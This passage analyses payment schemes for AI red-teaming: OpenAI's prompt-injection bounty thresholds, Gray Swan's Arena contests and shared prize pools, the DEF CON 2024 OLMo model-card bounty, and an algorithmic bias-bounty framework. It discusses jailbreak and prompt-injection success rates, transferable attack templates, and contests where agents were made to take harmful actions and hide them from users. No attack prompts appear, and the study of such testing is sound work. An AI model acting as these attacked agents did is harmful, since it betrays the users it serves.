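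OpenAI's rules are also less strict in practice than the 50% figure suggests. OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", according to the programme's page as quoted in the critique. The researcher has to prove that her result was not a fluke. The exception is sensible, but it makes the reward harder to predict, because she must run hundreds of tests before she knows whether OpenAI will consider the impact high enough.

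### What it costs to check a rare failure

The best argument for a high threshold is that flaws with low success rates take more work to check. If a report claims a 50% success rate, a triager can reject the claim with reasonable confidence after five failures in a row, since a flaw that worked half the time would produce that result only 3% of the time. Rejecting a claimed rate of 1% with similar confidence takes 299 failures in a row. The last column of the table therefore shows the triager's workload as well as the attacker's.

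If each test of an agent costs 50 cents, rejecting a false claim of a flaw that appears in 50% of tests costs $2.50, and rejecting a false claim of one that appears in 1% of tests costs about $150. If only one report in 20 is genuine, as at curl in 2025, and the rest claim 1% flaws, OpenAI would spend about $2,850 rejecting the other 19, more than ten times its minimum reward for the genuine one. At the 50% threshold, it would spend less than $50.

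Automated checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly reports a success in 1% of tests, then 300 tests of a flaw that does not exist have a 95% chance of producing at least one apparent success, which somebody has to examine by hand. False successes are a smaller problem for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a record of the agent's actions shows whether it sent the file, while the harmfulness of an answer is often a matter of opinion.

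A lower threshold would also attract more guesses, because a false claim of a rare failure is harder to disprove. Google already seems to receive many guesses. It says it now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. It also suspended product reports in its open-source programme because of invalid automated submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027.

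None of this shows that 50% is the right threshold. A flaw that works 10% of the time takes only 29 tests to check, or $14.50 at the same assumed cost per test, and it is almost as useful as a 50% flaw to an attacker who can retry. Even a 1% flaw would be worth checking if it let an attacker empty users' bank accounts. OpenAI could set a lower threshold for the most severe harms and ask researchers to submit a script that repeats the attack, along with a refundable deposit to cover the tests. For a 1% flaw, the deposit would have to be about $150, which is a lot to risk for a $250 reward but not for a $7,500 one.

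## Shared prize pools in Gray Swan's competitions

A developer that runs a bounty doesn't know how many valid reports it will have to pay for. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, avoids this by fixing the total payout in advance. Since September 2024 it has run contests on a website called the Arena, where anyone can attack AI models for a share of the prize money. According to Gray Swan, the first contest offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants.

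The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, was much larger. Its main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Participants attacked agents with simulated tools, such as a medical assistant that could look up patients' records. Gray Swan specified 44 target behaviours, released in four weekly waves, and ran the agents on 22 models whose names it hid.

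### Five ways to share out $171,800

The contest rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the money into five parts:

| Part | Total | Who earned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third and the top 100 overall |
| Equal shares | $45,000 | Everyone with accepted breaks, up to a cap |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on one model |
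| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 to each of the first 50 new users to score a break |

Half the money depended on rank. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, a single large prize works best when there is one object to find, but Gray Swan wanted breaks of many behaviours on many models, so it paid the top 100 people. First place overall earned $2,000 and tenth place $500, while the next 90 people shared $35,000, or $389 each on average. The first three waves also had separate rankings, and everyone started each wave from zero, which gave latecomers a chance.

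Rank prizes motivate people only while their rank might change. A beginner who would never reach the top 100 had little to gain from them, but the equal shares gave her a reason to look for another break.

The $300 bounties rewarded breaking every behaviour in a wave on a given model. Someone who had broken eight of nine did not earn the bounty until she broke the ninth, which was probably the hardest. Each model had its own bounty in each wave, so once people had claimed the bounties on the easy models, only those on the difficult models were left.

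Gray Swan offered $10,000 for needless refusals, the opposite failure to a successful attack. A developer that trains only on successful attacks may end up with a model that refuses too much. Gray Swan required the refusals each person submitted to differ meaningfully from one another, a stricter condition than it set for breaks.

The prizes for newcomers served to recruit talent. A first break could earn $100, far more than a share of the pool would pay. Gray Swan benefits directly from new talent, and Gray Swan (2025) says that by June 2025 it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from its participants. The company also offered the ten highest-ranked people in the agent challenge fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which some may have valued more than the cash.

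### How a shared pool dilutes

The $45,000 for equal shares consisted of three pools of $15,000, one for the first two waves together and one for each of the others. Gray Swan divided each pool by the number of breaks, so the price of a break fell as people found more:

| Breaks in the pool | Price per break | Earnings from 100 breaks | Breaks needed to earn $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | $5 | $500 | 20 |
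| 7,500 | $2 | $200 | 50 |
| 15,000 | $1 | $100 | 100 |

Only the first 15,000 breaks counted. The price therefore couldn't fall below $1, but anyone who scored after that earned nothing from the pool.

A red teamer competing for a shared pool doesn't know how much each break will pay while she is working. She might make 100 breaks expecting $500 and receive $100 because many others joined after her. The organiser then gets five times as many breaks for the same money. Every rival's success reduces her payment, though usually only a little, even on a model she has never attacked, whereas under a bounty like OpenAI's she loses money only if a rival reports the same fault first.

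Participants made about 62,000 breaks. If the cap applied to each pool separately, the three pools covered at most 45,000 of them, so at least 17,000 breaks earned no share. At least one pool must also have reached the cap and paid $1 a break.

A minimum payout made the shares less equal than they looked. Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100 across all the prizes, and carried smaller sums over to future contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, so the average was about 31 breaks each, worth $31 at the lowest price. Gray Swan (2025) says that 161 people won cash, or about one participant in 12.

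### What counts as one break

Gray Swan counted only one break per person for each combination of model and behaviour. Without this limit, someone with one working attack could have changed a word and submitted it again, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Because the prize pool was shared, any money awarded for the copies would have reduced the other participants' winnings.

The limit also put a ceiling on each person's score. The five highest-ranked participants all finished with 924 breaks. That equals 44 behaviours times 21 models, so they had probably broken everything open to them (Gray Swan had added two of the 22 models late). Speed decided their order and therefore their prizes, which ranged from $2,000 for first place to $1,000 for fifth. A second technique against a target they had already broken would not have raised their score, however dangerous it was.

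Any number of people could break the same model on the same behaviour. If the 62,000 breaks follow the same counting rule, about 64 people broke each combination of model and behaviour on average. That many successes show a developer that the attack is easy to find, but the 64th probably reveals little more that the developer can fix.

A single technique could also count again for every model and behaviour it worked on. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest and found one template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. The number of breaks is therefore a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses a model has, or to whether its failures are isolated or systematic.

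An experiment with automated attack tools suggests that this matters for defence. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026), researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks found by one tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where they knew the original model was weak. At worst, the copy trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. The researchers partly blame tools that reuse one trick in different words. The test was small, and people may vary their attacks more than these tools did, but a sponsor that pays per break could easily end up buying reworded versions of the same attack too.

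Paying the same for every break also ignores differences in harm. Gray Swan's rules listed a homework helper completing a student's whole assignment and an unauthorised transaction as examples of forbidden results. Each counted as one break, although a bank would pay far more to learn about the transaction. Gray Swan chose the 44 behaviours beforehand, so it could have weighted each one by harm instead of grading 62,000 breaks individually, which would have been impractical.

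Attacks also varied in difficulty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks through hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Both types of attack earned the same. Other contests have tried to account for difficulty. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes a prompt injection contest that opened in December 2024, in which the top four teams shared $10,000 by rank. Microsoft ranked teams by points and gave more points for harder levels.

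Gray Swan has tried other rules in later contests. In one, an attack counted only if it worked in every test case, which excluded attacks that had succeeded once by luck, and about 7% of submissions passed. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a small contest with four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. Unlike a count of breaks, a panel can reward originality, but it would struggle to read tens of thousands of entries.

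### What a break cost

The prompt injection contest of late 2025 was smaller and harder. Red teamers had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

| | Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
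| Breaks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per break | 29 | 31 |
| Prize money per break | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The two prices are only roughly comparable because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their count but kept reworded attacks. Neither price includes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models or judging the attacks.

The average reward in OpenAI's security bounty in early 2026 would have bought a sponsor more than 200 breaks at $2.77 each. This comparison understates the contest's cost, because OpenAI doesn't pay for the same finding 64 times. Dividing the $171,800 by the 968 combinations of model and behaviour may be fairer, and gives about $177 for each.

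The number of breaks in the prompt injection contest also rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau. In ordinary bug bounties, Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of another discovery falls with each one she makes. The results probably differ because many people can score with the same weakness in a model, whereas a software company pays for each bug once.

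### Do equal prices send people to the weakest models?

If every break pays the same, time spent on a weak model should earn more than time spent on a strong one. Gray Swan's figures for the agent challenge make it possible to check whether participants behaved accordingly:

| Model | Attempts | Breaks | Success rate | Earnings per 1,000 attempts at $1 a break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | $15 |
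| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% | $16 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | $24 |
| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% | $62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | $65 |

Participants made 44% more attempts on the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on Llama 3.3, even though an attempt on Llama was worth more than four times as much.

The limit of one break per person, model and behaviour probably explains most of this. A participant soon runs out of breaks she can earn money for on a weak model, so she moves on to stronger ones, where each break takes longer. Rank prizes and the unclaimed $300 bounties gave her more reason to move on. Hiding the models' names may also have helped, because nobody could go straight to a model with a poor reputation.

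In the prompt injection contest, by contrast, participants made fewer attempts on the hardest model to break than on the easiest. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 0.5%, and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a success rate of 8.5%. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. If Opus was typical, each person tried it about 80 times on average. At a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, someone who tried 80 times had about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing, so many may have given up.

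That would be a loss for the sponsors, because breaks of Opus, the strongest model, were the most valuable. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Breaking Opus also took about 200 attempts on average, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so paying equally for the effort would mean paying about 17 times as much for a break of Opus.

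A small change to the pools would partly achieve this. Suppose Gray Swan had split the $45,000 of the agent challenge equally among the 22 models, and divided each model's $2,045 among the breaks of that model. A break of Llama 3.3 would have paid 41 cents, and a break of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) $1.27. A thousand attempts would have earned $27 on Llama and $19 on Claude, instead of $65 and $15. Nobody would have had to estimate each model's difficulty beforehand, because the payment per break would have depended on how many breaks were found.

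Such a correction would still be useful. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in a separate late-2026 Gray Swan test of prompt injection, the chance that one of 15 attacks would compromise a model ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

### A few people with most of the skill

The ten highest-ranked participants in the agent challenge, about 0.5% of the total, made 14% of the breaks and earned 31% of the money. The fourth-placed participant earned $9,262, the most of the ten, while the fifth earned $3,659 for the same number of breaks (924). Their prizes for overall rank differed by only $250, so most of the gap must have come from other parts of the scheme, probably the $300 bounties and the weekly rankings.

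Dziemian and colleagues likewise conclude that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the prompt injection contest. They identified five attack families that worked across several models and scenarios with little change. Four of these families each came entirely from a different person. Without those four people, the models would probably have looked safer than they were.

A sponsor therefore has good reason to worry that these participants won't come back. Even the fourth-placed participant's $9,262 amounts to $100 an hour only if she spent less than 93 hours on the contest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who entered more than 1,000 of the Arena's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch the models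 fail.

### Why government institutes judged the breaks

Most of the people involved in a competition have an interest in whether an attack is judged successful. Participants want a lenient judge, developers want their own models to do well, and Gray Swan sells security testing to those developers. In the agent challenge, a panel of AI judges, which UK AISI helped calibrate, gave instant verdicts. Anyone who disagreed with a verdict could ask for a human review, and UK AISI handled all of these appeals.

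Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, during the final wave, that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a co-judge. UK AISI was also the main sponsor and wanted the data for its research, so it had some stake in the contest, but it had no model competing.

The fixed prize fund also makes fair judging easier. Gray Swan's sponsors had already committed their money, so rejecting a break only left more for the other participants, whereas Anthropic saves money when it gives a jailbreak a lower grade.

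The prompt injection contest relied less on judgement. In 39 of its 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In 34 scenarios, an AI judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10, and an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on experience from earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. A few payments may therefore have depended on a fairly arbitrary cutoff.

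Government institutes also receive the attacks. CAISI, as the American institute was later named, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use data from the prompt injection contest to improve its own security tests. UK AISI also received the full data. Each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the earlier agent challenge, the sponsoring developers had received all the data.

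The attacks are valuable to Gray Swan too. In its rules for the agent challenge, the company promised participants that it did not train its own defences on their attacks. Forbes has since reported that it uses Arena data to train its automated attack tool and the filter it sells to block harmful requests. The promise may have covered only that contest. Still, it is hard to judge whether $2.77 is a fair price for a break without knowing who will go on using it.

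### The $300,000 relaunch

Gray Swan turned the prompt injection contest into a series, with new scenarios in each round. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the contest offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November.

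*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest a public bug bounty against "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Breaks should therefore be closer to flaws that could hurt actual users. If Gray Swan kept the proportions of 2025, about $150,000 would go to rank prizes and $79,000 to equal shares. With 79,000 breaks, each would still earn $1 from the equal shares.

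More money may be necessary because, according to Gray Swan's chief executive Matt Fredrikson, fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. He told Kahn that in the first contest red teamers broke some models within minutes, and that clever ones could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much harder to break, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

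Membership figures don't reflect this. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people involved. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 researchers, but only 464 people took part in the prompt injection contest of late 2025.

Both 2025 contests offered about $86 in prizes per participant. If the new contest also drew 464 people, the average would be almost $650. Prizes that size might bring back some experts, but they can't quickly create new ones. Gray Swan has therefore added challenges for beginners, training certificates and a route from the Arena to paid testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

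Automation may make human skill less scarce, but it could also dilute payments from the shared pool. The 2025 rules required participants to write every attack by hand. If half the 44 behaviours appeared in the first two waves, one person could make at most 484 breaks in those waves. Twenty-five entrants with tools that achieved every possible break would have added about 12,000 breaks and cut the payment per break from $5 to $1 for everyone else.

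Such tools already exist. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its automated red teamer, GPT-Red, on a copy of the prompt injection contest, where it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that human red teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but others will probably build similar tools.

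Gray Swan had already relaxed its ban in one hacking contest, where participants could deploy AI agents at any point, according to its paper *Machine-in-the-Middle*. The relaunched Arena requires a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. This rule is mainly meant to contain the agents, since an unattended one could cause damage if it escaped the test environment. Requiring a human operator does not prevent dilution if participants can use AI to write their attacks. In that case, Gray Swan would have to pay for something scarcer than a successful attempt, such as a technique that nobody else in the contest had found.

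## The 2024 bounty on the OLMo model at DEF CON

In August 2024, AI Village, a volunteer group that hosts AI events at the hacker conference DEF CON, ran a bounty there called Generative Red Team 2. The organisers tried to pay for evidence that a model failed on a whole class of requests, which is scarcer than a successful attack. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, with a second model, WildGuard, filtering harmful requests and answers. According to Fortune (2024), the organisers also wanted to develop a process for writing and sharing reports about AI models, like the one that has long existed for software bugs.

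*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the judges' account of the event. The organisers opened the event by telling a packed room of hackers that they would fail to find any flaws. This was a joke, since the organisers had deliberately made claims about OLMo that no model could meet. Over the next two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 from a $10,000 pool.

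The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. They acted as a company deciding how to respond to each report, and participants could appeal their decisions to independent experts. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* gave the payment rule as "Model documentation changes -> Bounty paid".

### Judging a model against its own documentation

The documentation was OLMo's model card, a public description of what the model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had proposed using such cards to decide what counts as a flaw in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, and the DEF CON event was a trial of their idea. This requires a card to contain claims that evidence can contradict. OLMo's card, for example, included the claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members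 of minority groups.

The judges graded reports on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out:

| Criterion | Question for the judges | Best grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance | Does the behaviour violate the model card, so that the card or the model should change? | Violation |
| Consistency | Do published evaluations already cover this behaviour? | Unknown |
| Evidence | Did the participant collect her examples soundly, and do the statistics support her claim? | Adequate and sound |

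The best grade for consistency was "unknown" because the organisers most wanted reports on behaviour that nobody had tested. A participant could still challenge a published result but needed stronger proof. The criterion therefore roughly measured how much a report added to what was already known.

A developer that judges reports against its model card can save money by claiming less in the card. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with a Mistral model's card, which is so sparse that reporters have little to contradict. They suggest that once enough people use a model for some purpose, the developer should have to accept reports about that use even if the card doesn't cover it. They also want an independent panel to settle disputes, because the developer may be the only party able to check whether a flaw exists.

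### Why one bad answer was not enough

People expect a language model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may only confirm an error rate that the developer has already published. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where reporting one missed e-mail is of little use but reporting an easy way to get any e-mail past the filter is valuable.

If every bad answer counted as a separate vulnerability, the developer might also have to disclose billions of them, even if they all had the same cause. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a widely used model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic content will still produce billions of toxic answers.

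The judges wanted a set of examples that represented a whole class of requests, and the model's failure rate on that set. They asked how the participant had chosen the examples, what she had done to them and how many she had. AI Village suggested, for example, taking the 1,000 most popular songs on Spotify and testing whether the model would reproduce their lyrics.

Suppose a participant wants to show that OLMo refuses fewer than 95% of toxic questions about some group. If she asks 20 questions and the model answers four, she has good evidence, because a model that met the 95% standard would answer four or more only about 2% of the time. She needs many more questions to show a smaller shortfall. If the true refusal rate is 90%, she needs about 180 questions for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the rate is below 95%.

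She could also cheat by leaving out most of the refusals. If she asked 200 questions of a model that met the standard exactly, it would answer about ten. If she submitted those ten with only ten of the refusals, the model would appear to fail half the time. The organisers guarded against this by logging every prompt and answer, so the judges could check what she had left out.

Averages are a poor standard for the most dangerous failures. Cattell and colleagues accept that some behaviour is so unacceptable that a single instance should count. Giving working instructions for a biological weapon would surely qualify, however many similar requests the model had refused.

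### A $50 tier, and a flood of jailbreaks

Most participants brought single examples anyway. After half a day of judging, the organisers changed the rules, as AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains. They increased the bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that required a change to the model card. They also added a $50 tier for participants who found a valid prompt that made the model violate the card, and encouraged them to build it into a stronger case.

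The judges then went back over all the reports they had received and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. By the end of the first day they had excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only if the participant showed a more general failure.

The two prices explain why the judges had to act so quickly. A systematic report earns $500 and a single example earns $50, so single examples pay better whenever each takes less than a tenth of the time. If a systematic report takes six hours, it earns about $83 an hour, and the threshold for a single example is 36 minutes. Someone who already has a working jailbreak and can apply it to a new subject in 15 minutes earns $200 an hour from single examples.

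Uncertainty about whether the judges will accept a submission makes single examples even more attractive. If the judges accept 80% of single examples but only 40% of systematic reports, a single example is worth $40 on average and a systematic report $200. Producing many single examples then earns more than writing systematic reports if each example takes less than a fifth of the time a report does, or 72 minutes.

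Finding an example also takes little skill. AI Village noted that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, it takes about 100 guesses on average to find a failure. At one guess a minute, an unskilled participant would earn $30 an hour. If all 495 participants had submitted one valid example each, the payouts would have totaled $24,750, about two and a half times the whole pool.

Excluding jailbreaks stopped the flood of submissions but also shut out beginners who had found only one. A limit per person would still have given beginners some early encouragement. Each participant could have earned $50 for each of up to three single examples, and a fourth would have earned nothing unless it helped the participant earn the $500.

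The emphasis on jailbreaks is surprising because the organisers had told participants there were easier ways to earn a bounty. They ranked six strategies from easy to hard. The easiest was to pick a risky use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measure where the model was unsafe. Finding systematic weaknesses in the filter ranked fifth. Both could earn $500. Yet the vast majority of reports concerned the filter, probably because people who attend DEF CON enjoy getting past controls. The $50 tier paid many of them for something they would have done anyway.

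### Two participants who learned the difference

McGregor and colleagues follow two participants, whom they call the security engineer and the policy researcher. The security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges would not accept them. He earned some money from the $50 tier, but was frustrated again when jailbreaks were excluded from it. After several conversations with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties, plus a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". He earned $2,350 in all, so the remaining $350 presumably came from seven $50 payments.

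McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have won the larger awards without both the early payments and the stricter rule that followed. This is the judges' opinion about one participant, and nobody ran the event without a $50 tier for comparison. Still, it makes sense that a newcomer who has never compiled statistical evidence would give up if his first several attempts earned nothing.

The judges' feedback may have mattered as much as the money. Farley, a participant who may be the same man, described asking the judges what a model card was and whether he needed statistics. He then resubmitted a report with nine more prompts, the percentage of wrong answers and the part of the card he was disputing. By the end of the first day he had submitted six reports, four of which had earned rewards.

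The policy researcher's story matches Shea-Blymyer's in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He too started with a jailbreak, and earned his first bounty after the judges advised him to add statistics. On the second day, the new rules confused him until he talked to an organiser and realised he should be attacking the model card, not the model. The card didn't state whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, so he tested that.

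He submitted eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information, along with the success rate of each. The judges replied that he was close to a top-tier bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more and won the grand prize for the best single submission. The Allen Institute changed the model card to warn that the model might give professional advice and that users should not treat it as a substitute for a qualified professional.

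The developer's gain is less clear. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which participants had not seen. The institute therefore already knew the use was unsuitable, and the prize paid mostly for evidence and a better model card. McGregor and colleagues expect the new warning to make responsible users much less likely to repeat known incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, because it depends on lawyers reading a model card, and the model can still invent cases.

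Most of the 495 participants earned nothing. At most 102 could have been paid, because the smallest payment was $50 and the security engineer alone received almost a third of the money.

### What it cost to judge 200 reports

McGregor and colleagues liken judging each report to a small peer review. Even over two full eight-hour days, the panel had to handle a report every five minutes on average. To keep up, it checked the simplest things first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they showed one example of a failure the developer already knew about.

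The judging could easily have cost more than the bounties. If each report had taken one expert half an hour at $100 an hour, judging would have cost $10,000, compared with $7,400 in bounties. The organisers did not publish how many hours it took. A panel that pays for systematic evidence should receive fewer reports than one that pays for single examples, but each report takes longer to check.

Some decisions also required knowledge that AI researchers don't usually have. The panel consulted legal experts and had to judge whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's culture. For example, an image of a religious figure may be taboo in one country and celebrated in another. On the second day the organisers began requiring reports in English, because the judges had struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese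 and Korean. This made the work manageable, but the bounty no longer paid for failures that occur only in other languages.

McGregor and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. The developer would then have fewer difficult reports to judge, but its users would lose something that might have worked well.

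### The tested system did not match the documented one

While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the judges had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still answer. This setting made jailbreaks easier, and participants didn't know about it.

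McGregor and colleagues say that many of the reports reflected this setting directly or indirectly. Some of the $50 payments may therefore have gone to repeated evidence of one problem that an engineer could fix in a single place. The problem was worth finding, like the deployment error in Anthropic's first bounty, but the developer needed to learn about it only once. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers document the whole system that produces an answer, including its filters and how they connect to the model.

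They also recommend that developers build their schemes around systematic violations and give limited recognition to single examples. A reputation system like those on software bounty platforms would filter out people who submit data that contradict their claims, as happened in several reports at DEF CON. A report template and published examples of successful reports would save judges from explaining the same things to each newcomer. Their most important technical request is a tool that lets participants label each answer as safe or unsafe, because the automated scores at the event confused people more than they helped.

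### What later schemes kept

Three contributors to McGregor and colleagues' paper also contributed to FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026. Longpre and colleagues cite the DEF CON event as a pilot that showed structured testing by outsiders could work on a large scale. The FLARE-AI form has fields for the policy that a flaw violates, the steps to reproduce it and statistical evidence.

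FLARE-AI does not keep the strict burden of proof. Statistical evidence is optional, and only six fields are compulsory. Its definition of a flaw also covers implicit policies, so a developer can't rule out a report by leaving something out of its model card. These looser rules are easier to justify for a reporting form than for a bounty, since nobody earns $50 for each example. Even so, security researchers who tried early versions warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a check for exact copies would miss most of these near-duplicates.

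OpenAI's safety bounty also doesn't pay for lucky successes, but its 50% rule for prompt injection measures how reliably an attack works. The DEF CON judges cared more about how many different requests caused the same kind of failure. An attack that works every time on one request would meet OpenAI's threshold but not qualify for the $500 tier at DEF CON. AI Village has since extended its approach with *Generative Red Team 3*, which offers bounties for showing that a model's published evaluations are incomplete or wrong.

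## Payment in proportion to measured improvement

The judges at DEF CON had to read every report and decide how much it added to what the Allen Institute already knew. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) proposed a bounty that automates this decision. Participants submit repairs to a model, the system measures how much each repair lowers the error rate, and the developer can pay in proportion.

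The framework suits models that predict something with a known right answer, such as whether a person in a census has a job. Globus-Harris and colleagues use "bias" narrowly, to mean that a model makes more errors than necessary on some group.

### From a submission to a repaired model

A participant, or "bias hunter", submits a pair of programs. The first, *g*, picks out a group of cases on which the current model does badly, for example women over 60 in clerical jobs. The second, *h*, is a replacement model that makes fewer errors on that group, though it may be useless for everybody else.

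The system tests the claim on held-out data, cases with known answers that the hunter has never seen. It measures the group's share of all cases, μ, and the improvement on the group, Δ, which is the old model's error rate there minus that of *h*. If μ × Δ is large enough, the system accepts the pair, and the model then uses *h* for cases in the group and its old method for all others.

A hunter who only had to submit a list of mistakes could pick a few cases the model happened to get wrong, but a rule like *g* also has to work on cases she hasn't seen. Requiring *h* excludes groups that are simply difficult. A face recognition system will do badly on blurred photographs, but so would any other system, so paying someone to point this out doesn't help a developer improve its model.

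Groups can overlap, so a later fix for office workers might undo part of an earlier fix for women. After each update, the system checks the groups it accepted before. If an older version of the model did noticeably better on one of these groups, the system sends that group's cases back to the older version.

### Why the bill has a ceiling

An accepted fix changes nothing outside its group. Inside the group, which makes up a share μ of all cases, the error rate falls by Δ, so the model's overall error rate falls by μΔ. Suppose the developer pays *c* × μΔ for each fix, where *c* is a price it sets beforehand. If *e*₀ is the starting error rate and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the rates after each fix, the total for *n* fixes is

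*c*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) + *c*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) + … + *c*(*e*ₙ₋₁ − *e*ₙ) = *c*(*e*₀ − *e*ₙ).

All the rates in between cancel out, and an error rate can't fall below zero, so the developer never pays more than *c* × *e*₀. Sending cases back to an older version may lower the error further, but the developer doesn't have to pay anyone for that.

Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases and *c* is $1 million. A hunter finds a group that makes up 10% of cases and lowers its error rate from 40% to 25%. Then μ is 0.10 and Δ is 0.15, so she earns 0.10 × 0.15 × $1 million = $15,000, and the model's overall error rate falls to 18.5%. The developer will pay at most $200,000 however many hunters take part, or at most $80,000 if even the best possible model would be wrong in 12% of cases. Gray Swan's sponsors also knew their maximum cost in advance, but they had committed the money whether or not the breaks made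 any model safer.

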